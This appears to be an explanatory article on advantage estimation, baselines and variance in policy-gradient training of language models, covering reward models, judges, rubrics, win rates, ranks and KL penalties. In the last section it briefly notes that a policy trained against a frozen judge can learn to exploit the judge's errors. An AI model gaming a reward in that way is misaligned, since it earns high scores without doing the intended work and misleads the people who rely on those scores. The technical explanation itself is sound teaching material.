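# Advantage estimation and variance in online policy-gradient training of language models from feedback

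## What is an advantage, and why does training need one?

In policy-gradient training, a language model writes responses to prompts, and a person, a program or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The advantage of a response is how much better it scored than the model's average response to the same prompt. It determines how far, and in which direction, the response moves the model. Nobody can compute the advantage exactly for a real language model, so every training run uses an estimate, and errors in the estimate cause errors in the model's updates.

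The mathematics comes from work on small neural networks in the 1980s and early 1990s, and is now used in both main kinds of reinforcement learning for language models. In *Lecture 3* of a course on the subject, Lambert points out that the same algorithms apply whether the reward comes from a network trained on human preferences or from a program that checks a piece of mathematics or code.

### The training loop

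In each pass through the training loop, the software draws a prompt $x$, such as a request to explain photosynthesis, from a collection. The model generates a response $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a scorer returns a number, the reward $R(x,y)$. The software then makes a small change to the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and the loop repeats with the updated model. Real systems follow the same steps but process many prompts and responses together before each change.

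Chance enters because the model does not give one fixed answer. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks among them at random, so the same prompt can lead to a good explanation on one attempt and a muddled one on the next. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses, the model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward, the average over all prompts and all the responses the policy might give:

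$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[R(x,y)]$$

To increase the expected reward $J$, the software needs the gradient of $J$, which lists, for each weight, how quickly $J$ would rise if that weight alone increased a little. Moving the weights a small step along the gradient increases $J$.

### A gradient from sampled rewards

Two things stand in the way of computing that gradient directly. There are far too many possible responses to sum over, and the reward often has no derivative at all: a unit test passes or fails, a judge prints a verdict. A short piece of algebra gets round both. For a single prompt, and because the reward of a given response does not depend on the weights,

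$$\nabla J = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y) = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. Putting this in,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy itself produces, and sampling can estimate an average. So the software draws a response and computes

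$$\hat g = R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams (1992) introduced in a slightly more general form in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes this response more likely, and the reward only multiplies that gradient. Bista (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning* that the software differentiates the policy's log-probability and never the reward, so the reward can come from a simulator, a human opinion or a yes-or-no check.

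### Two responses, two rewards

The estimator is right on average, but it can be wrong on a single draw, and a small example shows by how much. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 10 and B with reward 11. The policy has one parameter, a logit $\theta$, which the logistic function turns into the probability of B, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, the two responses are equally likely.

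The expected reward is $10 + p$, and its true gradient is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. The gradient is positive because B is better, so $\theta$ should increase. For this kind of policy, the gradient of the log-probability is $1-p = 0.5$ when B is drawn and $-p = -0.5$ when A is drawn. REINFORCE therefore returns $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ for B and $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$ for A. These estimates average to the true gradient of 0.25, but both are far from it, and the estimate from A, which is drawn half the time, has the wrong sign.

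The estimator's bias, the gap between its average and the true value, is zero. Its variance, the average squared distance of the estimates from their average, is $5.25^2$, or about 27.6. Averaging independent draws divides the variance by the number of draws, so it would take 441 draws just to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient.

Both rewards are large and positive, so the update raises the probability of whichever response is sampled. B gains on A only because a push of 5.5 is slightly larger than a push of 5. Williams described this situation for a single unit with two outputs and rewards that are always positive. The unit follows a kind of biased random walk and has some chance of settling permanently on the worse output.

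### Subtracting a baseline

The remedy is to subtract a number from the reward before multiplying. That number is the baseline $b$, and the estimator becomes

$$\hat g = \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In the two-response case the effect depends a great deal on the number chosen, while the mean does not move at all:

| Baseline | Estimate if B comes up | Estimate if A comes up | Mean | Variance |
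|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 30 | −9.5 | 10 | 0.25 | 95.1 |

With a baseline of 10.5, A's reward is half a point below the baseline, so drawing A now lowers its probability. Both draws give the correct gradient, but only because the two responses are equally likely. Once the policy favours one of them, some noise returns. The last row shows that a badly chosen baseline can make the estimate noisier than having no baseline.

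The mean stays put for a general reason. The baseline adds the term $-b\,\nabla \log \pi$ to the estimator, and if $b$ does not depend on which response came up, the average of that term is

$$-b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so raising some must lower others, and subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Williams proved this for any baseline that is independent of the output given the input, so the baseline may vary from prompt to prompt. Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that it may even be random, as long as it is independent of the sampled response given the prompt. The average reward of other, independently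 sampled responses to the same prompt meets this condition.

The rule forbids a baseline that leaks information about the response under evaluation. If the baseline equaled the response's own reward, for example, the difference would always be zero, which would eliminate the variance but also prevent learning. In the two-response case, the estimate would be 0 while the true gradient is 0.25, so the error would be entirely bias. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, regard bias as more harmful than variance. High variance requires more samples, whereas a biased estimator can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. That argument is sound in the long run, but when the training budget is limited, a little bias can be worth accepting for a large reduction in variance, and several widely used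 methods do this.

### Value and advantage

A sensible baseline should reflect what the policy normally achieves on the prompt in hand. A reward of 6 is a triumph on a prompt where the policy averages 2 and a disappointment where it averages 9, and a single baseline for every prompt would treat the two cases alike. The policy's average reward from a given starting point is its value there:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(x,y)]$$

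The advantage of a response is its expected reward minus that value. When the scorer always returns the same number for the same response, this is simply

$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

In the worked case the value is 10.5, so B has an advantage of $+0.5$ and A has an advantage of $-0.5$. Advantages average to zero over the policy's own responses because they are measured from the policy's mean reward. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative, even if its reward was high in absolute terms.

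Schulman and colleagues observe that multiplying by the advantage gives "almost the lowest possible variance". It is only "almost" the lowest because the value is not quite the best baseline in general. The value is still the usual choice, but it has to be estimated, because the true value is an average over every response the policy could write and a training run samples only a handful. Some methods average the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, while others train a critic, a separate network that predicts the expected reward. Both approaches multiply the gradient by an advantage estimate, $R - b$, where $b$ is an estimate of the value.

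Subtracting a valid baseline changes only how reliably each update points in the right direction. As the proof above shows, it leaves the objective and the expected gradient unchanged. Bista warns against confusing a baseline with a bonus or a penalty, such as a length penalty added to the reward, which changes what the model learns to do.

### One number for a chain of tokens

So far a response has counted as a single choice. In fact it is a chain of choices, often thousands of them, and its probability is a product of token probabilities, each depending on the prompt and on everything already written. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the estimator becomes

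$$\hat g = \big(R(x,y) - b\big) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. In the usual set-up the scorer looks only at the finished response. Han and Hu write this as a reward of zero at every token except the one that ends the text. One number then multiplies the gradient of every token.

Each token has its own advantage, $Q - V$, where $V$ is the expected reward given the text so far and $Q$ is the expected reward if the policy writes that token next and then carries on as usual. Suppose the policy solves a mathematics problem half the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Partway through a response, it picks a substitution that raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, so that token has an advantage of 0.4. A few words later it writes "so", which leaves that chance unchanged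 and has an advantage of zero. If the answer is correct and the baseline is 0.5, the estimator multiplies the gradients of both tokens by 0.5. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state as a theorem that methods with one baseline per prompt give identical credit to preamble, filler and the decisive step.

This adds noise but not bias. The credit and blame given to a word that makes no difference eventually cancel out, but that can take a very large number of responses. Williams had already found the version of REINFORCE for sequences to be "especially slow", and attributed this to the way it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

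Longer responses increase the variance of the gradient. Because a language model's gradient is a vector with one entry per weight, He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, define its variance as the average squared distance between a sampled gradient and the mean gradient. They argue that this variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. They assume that each token adds about the same amount of noise and ignore correlations between tokens, which is a strong simplification because all the tokens share one reward. To check the prediction, they sampled 128 responses to a mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and measured the gradients in part of its last layer. The squared distances rose with length, about as predicted. The approximation therefore seems usable, though this evidence cannot establish that it holds for every model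 and task.

### Where the noise comes from

Williams identified three sources of randomness: the learner's input, its output, and the reward for that output. For a language model, these are the prompt, the response, and the score. Current training systems add a complication, because the policy that generated the response may differ slightly from the one being updated.

Sampling prompts adds variance to the gradient because each update uses only a few of them, and different prompts have different gradients. If the one-logit policy is given another prompt, on which both responses earn 5, the gradient on that prompt is zero because the rewards are equal. The true gradient across the two prompts is 0.125, but an update that draws one of them at random gets either 0.25 or 0, even with perfect advantages. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that the variance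 of a batch gradient splits into a part between prompts and a part among responses to the same prompt. With a given baseline and a fixed total number of responses, only the part between prompts depends on how the run spreads those responses over prompts, and it is smallest when each prompt gets a single response.

A baseline mainly reduces the noise that comes from sampling responses, as the fall from 27.6 to zero illustrated. It removes the part of that noise caused by the overall level of the rewards, but it does not separate lucky guesses from good reasoning or identify the token that made the difference.

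No valid baseline can remove the variance that comes from noisy scoring, because the baseline is set without knowledge of the judge's random error. Suppose the judge in the two-response case adds or subtracts a full point at random. With the baseline at 10.5, the estimate is now 0.75 half the time and −0.25 the other half, whichever response is sampled. The mean is still 0.25, but the variance has risen from zero to 0.25, and half the updates again point the wrong way. A judge that errs in the same direction every time adds no variance, but it steers the policy toward the wrong goal.

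The derivation of REINFORCE assumes that responses are sampled from the same policy whose gradient is computed. Han and Hu give two reasons this assumption often fails. First, large systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights. This is called training-inference mismatch. Second, systems that generate and train in parallel update the model while older responses are still in the queue. If uncorrected, the difference between the two policies introduces bias. Weighting each sample by an importance ratio, which is its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy, can correct this bias, but it increases variance.

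### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

Writers often confuse two distinctions about where the responses come from. Online training generates and scores responses during the run, while offline training uses a dataset completed before the run. On-policy training uses responses from the current policy, while off-policy training uses responses from an older version of it, another model or people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinctions in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, where online and offline refer to whether fresh interaction continues, and on-policy and off-policy refer to whose responses the learner trains on.

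A run can be online without being on-policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats being online as a matter of degree, measured by $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the copy of the model that generates text. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and offline when $s$ is infinite. The experiments also include values of 5, 10 and 100, which the paper calls semi-online. At $s = 100$ the system still generates new responses during training, but only the first update after each refresh uses responses from the current policy. The other 99 use responses from an older version of the model.

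An advantage is relative to a particular policy, so it changes as training changes the policy. When the two responses were equally likely, B's advantage was $+0.5$. Once training has raised B's probability to 90 per cent, the policy's average reward is 10.9, so B's advantage is only $+0.1$ even though its reward is still 11, and A's advantage has gone from $-0.5$ to $-0.9$. A stored advantage therefore starts to go out of date with the next update, while a stored reward can stay accurate until the scoring standard changes.

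## How do preferences and scores become advantages?

Advantages are calculated from a numerical reward for each response, but feedback often comes in another form. For example, a person may pick the better of two answers, or a judge (a language model prompted or trained to assess responses) may mark which items on a checklist a response satisfies. The training software has to convert these labels into rewards, and the conversion determines which differences between responses affect the update.

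The table shows six ways of turning feedback on a group of four responses into advantages. The responses, A to D from best to worst, answer a request to explain photosynthesis. In every method except ranks, each advantage is the reward minus the group's average reward.

| Label | Rewards of A, B, C, D | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 2.4, 1.4, 1.2, −1.0 | 1.4, 0.4, 0.2, −2.0 |
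| Judge's integer score | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| Judge's expected score | 9.0, 8.2, 7.8, 7.0 | 1, 0.2, −0.2, −1 |
| Rubric | 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.05, −0.05, −0.25 |
| Win rate in the group | 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/6, −1/6, −1/2 |
| Rank | 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th | 2, 2/3, −2/3, −2 |

All six rank A first and D last, but they differ on B and C and on how far D is behind the others. They also use different scales, which is one reason many systems then divide by the group's standard deviation.

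### Pairwise preferences

The usual way to get from comparisons to numbers is to train a reward model on stored preference labels. Training assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the two-response example. Zeng, Viano and colleagues derive this formula in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) by assuming that a labeller perceives each reward with an independent random error and picks the response whose reward seems larger. The errors must follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. With the rewards in the table, A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 55 per cent of the time.

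Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. If $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one, it maximises

$$\ell(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The likelihood depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to all four rewards, or any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the overall level of the rewards. Zeng and colleagues note that the solution becomes unique once the reward of one reference response is known.

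Policy-gradient training does not need that extra information, because a baseline computed separately for each prompt contains the same unknown constant:

$$\big(r_i + c(x)\big) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}\big(r_j + c(x)\big) = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j$$

Subtracting one average over all prompts would not cancel the prompt-dependent term $c(x)$, so every response to a prompt with a large enough $c(x)$ would get a positive advantage, however bad it was.

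In principle, the labels determine the size of the gaps between scores, since a gap of 1 always means a 73 per cent preference. In practice, the fitted size can be unreliable. If labellers always prefer A to D, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between them widens, so the fitted gap depends on when training stops and on what else constrains the network. D's advantage of −2.0 may therefore reflect these details of the fit more than the quality of D.

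### Scores from a judge

A judge can score a response directly, without a reward model, but integer scores are coarse. In the example, B and C both get 8, which is also the group average, so both have zero advantage and contribute nothing to the update, even though B is better.

The judge's token probabilities can recover some of this. Before printing a score, the judge assigns a probability $p(k)$ to each possible score $k$, and the expected score is

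$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,p(k)$$

Suppose the judge assigns B a 30 per cent probability of a 9, 60 per cent of an 8 and 10 per cent of a 7, and assigns C probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 per cent for the same scores. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the expected score is 8.2 for B and 7.8 for C.

Drawing a score at random from the same probabilities would be much noisier. B and C would tie 42 per cent of the time, and C would score higher 13 per cent of the time. The expected score has the same mean as a sampled score, so using it removes this noise without adding bias. Computing it requires the judge's token probabilities. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the expected score averages only over the final token, not over the other reasoning the judge could have written.

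The same choice comes up with yes-or-no verdicts. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the judge samples "True" or "False" and the response earns a fixed reward for "True". *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead uses the judge's probability that the response satisfies the criterion, in training on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. The probability adds little to the verdict when the judge is very confident, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that such probabilities cluster near 0 and 1.

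### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. For the photosynthesis prompt it might award 5 points for correct inputs and outputs, 3 for explaining how light becomes chemical energy, and 2 for staying under 200 words. If $s_k$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, the standard reward, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives it, is

$$R = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}\right)$$

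Criteria with negative weights describe faults to avoid, and the clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the example, all four responses get the inputs and outputs right, A and B explain the energy, and A and C are short enough. The four responses earn 10, 8, 7 and 5 points out of 10. Every response meets the most heavily weighted criterion, so subtracting the baseline removes its effect on the advantages.

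A weighted sum also lets easy criteria make up for a serious failure. A response that had the wrong inputs and outputs but met the other two criteria would score 0.5, the same as D, which is correct but incomplete. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers grouping criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets all of them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, count an easy reward only once a harder one passes a threshold. They found that larger weights on the harder reward do not always work alone, because a model may still optimize the easier one.

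There is a statistical argument for scoring many criteria. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the judge's errors on the criteria are independent and equally large, the noise variance of the total falls by a factor of

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

For weights of 5, 3 and 2, this is about 2.6, a little less than the 3 that equal weights would give. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors do not average away. In their set-up, a single judge call scores the whole rubric, so one misreading of the response could affect several criteria.

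#### Normalising before or after the sum

Subtracting the group average from each criterion's scores and then adding the results gives the same advantages as adding the scores first and then subtracting the group average. The order matters a good deal if the software also divides by the standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues use an example with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards to argue for normalising each reward before adding them. Suppose one response earns neither reward. GRPO, which normalises the sum, gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the other response earns both, so the better response is reinforced more strongly. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that summing first always gives the same advantage to responses with equal totals, even when their strengths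 differ.

Separate normalisation preserves more distinctions, but not all of them. Liu and colleagues add an example with three responses whose rewards are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1. They state that separate normalisation gives non-zero advantages here. That is true for each reward, but with equal weights the two sets of values cancel when added.

It can also magnify trivial ones. Suppose a judge gives four responses scores from 0 to 1 for accuracy and clarity, with equal weights:

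| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Advantage, sum first | Advantage, each criterion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.96 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.84 | −0.96 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | −1.04 | −1.00 |

The clarity scores barely differ, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes them count as much as accuracy. The update then discourages the accurate response 2 and encourages the inaccurate response 3. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) guards against this by ignoring a criterion unless its standard deviation exceeds 5 per cent of its score range. The clarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.028, so they would be ignored. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns of a related problem, that rescaling within a group could give full credit to the best response even when every response failed an essential criterion.

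The experiments in *GDPO* support separate normalisation. Over five runs training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, separate normalisation reached higher rewards than GRPO for both correctness and format. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3 per cent for one model and 2.3 per cent for another. But these rewards came from programs that check answers, formats and lengths. Judge scores are noisier, and the division would magnify that noise when responses hardly differ on a criterion, so the result may not carry over to judge scores without a safeguard like the one above.

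### Win rates

A judge can also compare the responses with one another. The win rate of response $i$ is the share of the other responses in its group that it beats:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(y_i \succ y_j)$$

A beats all three others, B beats two, C beats one and D beats none, so their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, as shown in the table. Every comparison produces one win and one loss, or half a win each for a tie, so the average win rate in any group is one half. The baseline doesn't need to be estimated, because the policy's value is exactly one half when the reward is a win against another response from the same policy. The win rates are still noisy, because a middling response can happen to be compared with weak or strong ones.

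Because the average win rate is fixed, it is the same for four excellent explanations as for four terrible ones. The average reward therefore cannot show whether training is working, and progress has to be measured another way. Win rates also discard the size of each gap in quality, so D's advantage is −1/2 whether it is slightly clumsier than C or complete nonsense. If the four responses are nearly identical, a judge that must pick a winner each time still produces large advantages from tiny differences.

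Comparing every pair also takes more judge calls than scoring each response once. A group of $G$ responses has $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so a group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of 8 scoring calls. Running each comparison in both orders, to cancel any preference for the response shown first, doubles that to 56. Rubrics can also require many calls. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) makes one yes-or-no call per criterion for each response, so ten criteria would mean 80 calls for the same group. The gap between pairwise comparison and single scoring widens with group size. Bhattarai and colleagues use 64 prompts with 32 responses each, which takes 2,048 scoring calls per step, while comparing every pair would take 31,744.

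#### Turning scores into win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, tested how much of the benefit comes from win rates and how much from a judge that compares outputs directly. They trained an image model, FLUX.1-dev, rather than a language model, using groups of eight images and scores from the reward model UnifiedReward. The scores kept rising while the images grew unnaturally dark. When the team instead compared the same scores within each group and trained on the resulting win rates, the images darkened much less.

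The gain was smaller on the paper's own benchmark, which measures how faithfully images follow their prompts. Training on scores reached 63.62, training on the same scores converted to win rates reached 64.32, and training with a model that compared the images directly reached 69.46. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching to that model. Randomly reversing 10 per cent of its verdicts lowered the result only to 67.92.

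Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to scores that lie close together, since dividing by their small standard deviation inflates tiny differences. This explanation is incomplete, because their method also divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which gives the advantages in every group the same overall spread as before. The conversion to win rates changes the spacing, so that one unusually high score can no longer dominate its group. That may be the real reason the method helped, though the experiment does not isolate this effect.

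### Ranks

Ranks give the same spacing without any pairwise comparisons. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, score each response with a reward model, sort the group and space the advantages evenly from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the response's rank. For four responses this gives 2, 2/3, −2/3 and −2, exactly four times the win-rate advantages. The two methods always agree in this way when there is one clear order. They can differ when a judge's pairwise verdicts contradict one another, because a single score per response never can.

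The argument for using ranks is that a reward model trained on comparisons predicts which response is better more reliably than it predicts how much better. In tests on summarisation and chat with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the rank-based method GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps. When GPT-5 compared outputs from the two methods at matching points in training, GOPO's win rate ranged from 46 to 62 per cent and was mostly a little over half.

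Some of that speed may come from larger steps. For groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 times as large under GOPO as under GRPO. According to the paper's analysis, this makes GOPO's gradients noisier and moves the policy away from its starting point faster. Ranks limit the influence of an extreme score, but they do not reduce variance overall.

Ranks also make the advantages depend entirely on the order of the responses. *GRRM* (2026) points out that a reversed pair pushes the policy the wrong way. Under ranks, swapping two nearly equal neighbours changes their advantages as much as swapping two very unequal ones. If four responses have identical scores and the software breaks the ties arbitrarily, it will still assign advantages of 2, 2/3, −2/3 and −2. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, average the tied ranks instead, which gives all four an advantage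 of zero. With this method, scores of 9, 8, 8 and 7 give advantages of 2, 0, 0 and −2.

G3PO also ranks responses by more than one standard, first by whether the final answer is correct and then, among equally correct responses, by a second model's score for the reasoning. In one example group of six, a wrong answer has the highest reasoning score. Ranking by that score alone would give it an advantage of 2, whereas G3PO gives it −0.4. Pronesti and colleagues report that G3PO's ranking beat both weighted sums and GDPO's separate normalisation of the same two rewards. Neither a small weight on correctness nor separate normalisation can guarantee that every correct answer outranks every wrong one.

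### Playing against a frozen copy

Training on win rates has an odd feature: if the policy plays against itself, it always wins half the time, so there seems to be nothing to improve. The gradient is not zero because the update treats the opponents as fixed. It increases

$$J(\theta;\bar\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi_\theta,\; y' \sim \pi_{\bar\theta}}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar\theta$ is a frozen copy of the current weights. After the update the opponent changes too, and the policy's expected win rate against it is one half again.

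This makes training a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The natural goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. If preferences follow a consistent order, beating each frozen copy in turn leads towards better responses. But preferences can form cycles, especially when responses have different strengths. For example, people might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity.

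No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can represent such a cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. Win rates can represent it, but the best response then depends on what the policy currently writes. If it writes A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, the expected win rates are 0.5 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.85 for C. Training therefore makes C more likely. Once C is common enough, B becomes the best response, and later A does. Each update beats the previous version of the policy, yet the policy may only be cycling through the same three responses. At equilibrium, it writes each response a third of the time.

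Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that can represent cycles. In its simplest form, the model places each response at an angle $\phi$ on a circle and scores a pair by the sine of the difference:

$$s(y_i, y_j) = \sin(\phi_i - \phi_j)$$

Swapping the responses flips the sign of the score, and three responses spaced evenly around the circle each beat the next. The full model uses several such planes, which can correspond to different qualities, such as factual accuracy or safety. It processes each response once and then calculates all the pairwise scores arithmetically, avoiding the 28 separate judge calls.

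To compute an advantage, the method averages each response's scores against the rest of the group in each plane, normalises each plane separately, and adds the results with weights that depend on the prompt. It reduces a plane's weight if that plane starts to dominate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with this method had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9 per cent for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model.

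The ability to represent cycles probably does not explain most of that gap, because a single plane can represent them and the version with one plane won only 44.2 per cent. The larger gain came from using three planes and normalising them separately. Normalising them together lowered the win rate by about 4 points and made the responses longer. Averaging also loses cycles within a group, since three responses that beat one another in a circle each average zero and so have no advantage. The tests used one starting model and one preference dataset, with an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge.

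### The KL penalty

Many runs also penalise the policy for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This penalty can go in the reward or be a separate term in the loss. PPO training of language models traditionally puts it in the reward, while GRPO popularized the separate loss term.

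Including the penalty in the reward changes the advantages. The software computes the log-ratio for each response, treats it as a fixed number and subtracts $\beta$ times that number from the reward. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratio is 6 for A and 2 for the others, the expected scores of 9.0, 8.2, 7.8 and 7.0 become rewards of 8.4, 8.0, 7.6 and 6.8. The advantages change from 1, 0.2, −0.2 and −1 to 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.9. A's advantage falls because A has moved furthest from the reference, and the others' advantages rise because the group average falls by more than their rewards do. If all four log-ratios were equal, the baseline would cancel the penalty.

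When the KL penalty is a separate loss term, it adds its own gradient to the update and does not change the advantages. This is often not equivalent to including the penalty in the reward. Changing the weights changes both the log-ratio of a given response and the probability of generating that response. The true gradient of the KL includes both effects, but differentiating an estimate of the KL in the loss captures only the change in the log-ratio.

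For the plain log-ratio, known as K1, this is fatal. Its derivative is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline does no harm. K1 in the loss therefore adds noise and, on average, no penalty at all. K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. GRPO instead uses an estimate called K3 in the loss:

$$\mathrm{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. K3 is an unbiased estimate of the KL and usually varies less than K1, but differentiating it in the loss gives a biased gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that following this gradient instead minimises the KL in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, one token at a time.

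They compared the options by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and K3 in the reward made runs collapse. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward did better. With $\beta = 0.05$, it raised Qwen's scores relative to K3 in the loss by 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training material. For Llama, the relative gains were 16 and 4 per cent. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, also recommends putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries correct the version in the loss.

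That advice needs a caveat for systems that, unlike the algorithms in Shah and colleagues' experiments, divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four responses score 8, $\beta$ is 0.01 and the log-ratios are 10, 12, 14 and 16. The penalised rewards differ by at most 0.06, but after the division the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as if the responses had differed greatly in quality. The penalty's strength therefore varies from prompt to prompt, whatever the value of $\beta$. Using ranks causes a similar problem. A penalty subtracted before sorting has no effect unless it changes the order, so developers have to subtract it from the advantages afterwards or add it to the loss.

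## How does training against a live judge differ from training against a fixed reward model?

A live judge is a language model that assesses responses during the training run. A fixed reward model also scores new responses, but it learned what to reward from preference labels on responses written before the run. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the labelled ones, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. A live judge that was never fitted to those labels avoids this problem. It usually costs more, because it has to read every response, and it can still be fooled. If its weights never change, a policy trained against it for long enough can learn what it gets wrong.

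### Three separate choices

The words "online" and "offline" cover three separate choices. The responses used for training may be fresh (generated by the current policy) or stored. The preference labels behind the update may be for fresh or stored responses. The scorer may stay frozen or change during the run.

| Method | Responses used for training | Responses with preference labels | Scorer during the run |
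|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization on stored pairs | Stored | Stored | None |
| Online direct preference optimization with a judge | Fresh | Fresh | Frozen |
| Reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model | Fresh | Stored | Frozen |
| Reinforcement learning with a prompted judge | Fresh | Fresh | Frozen |
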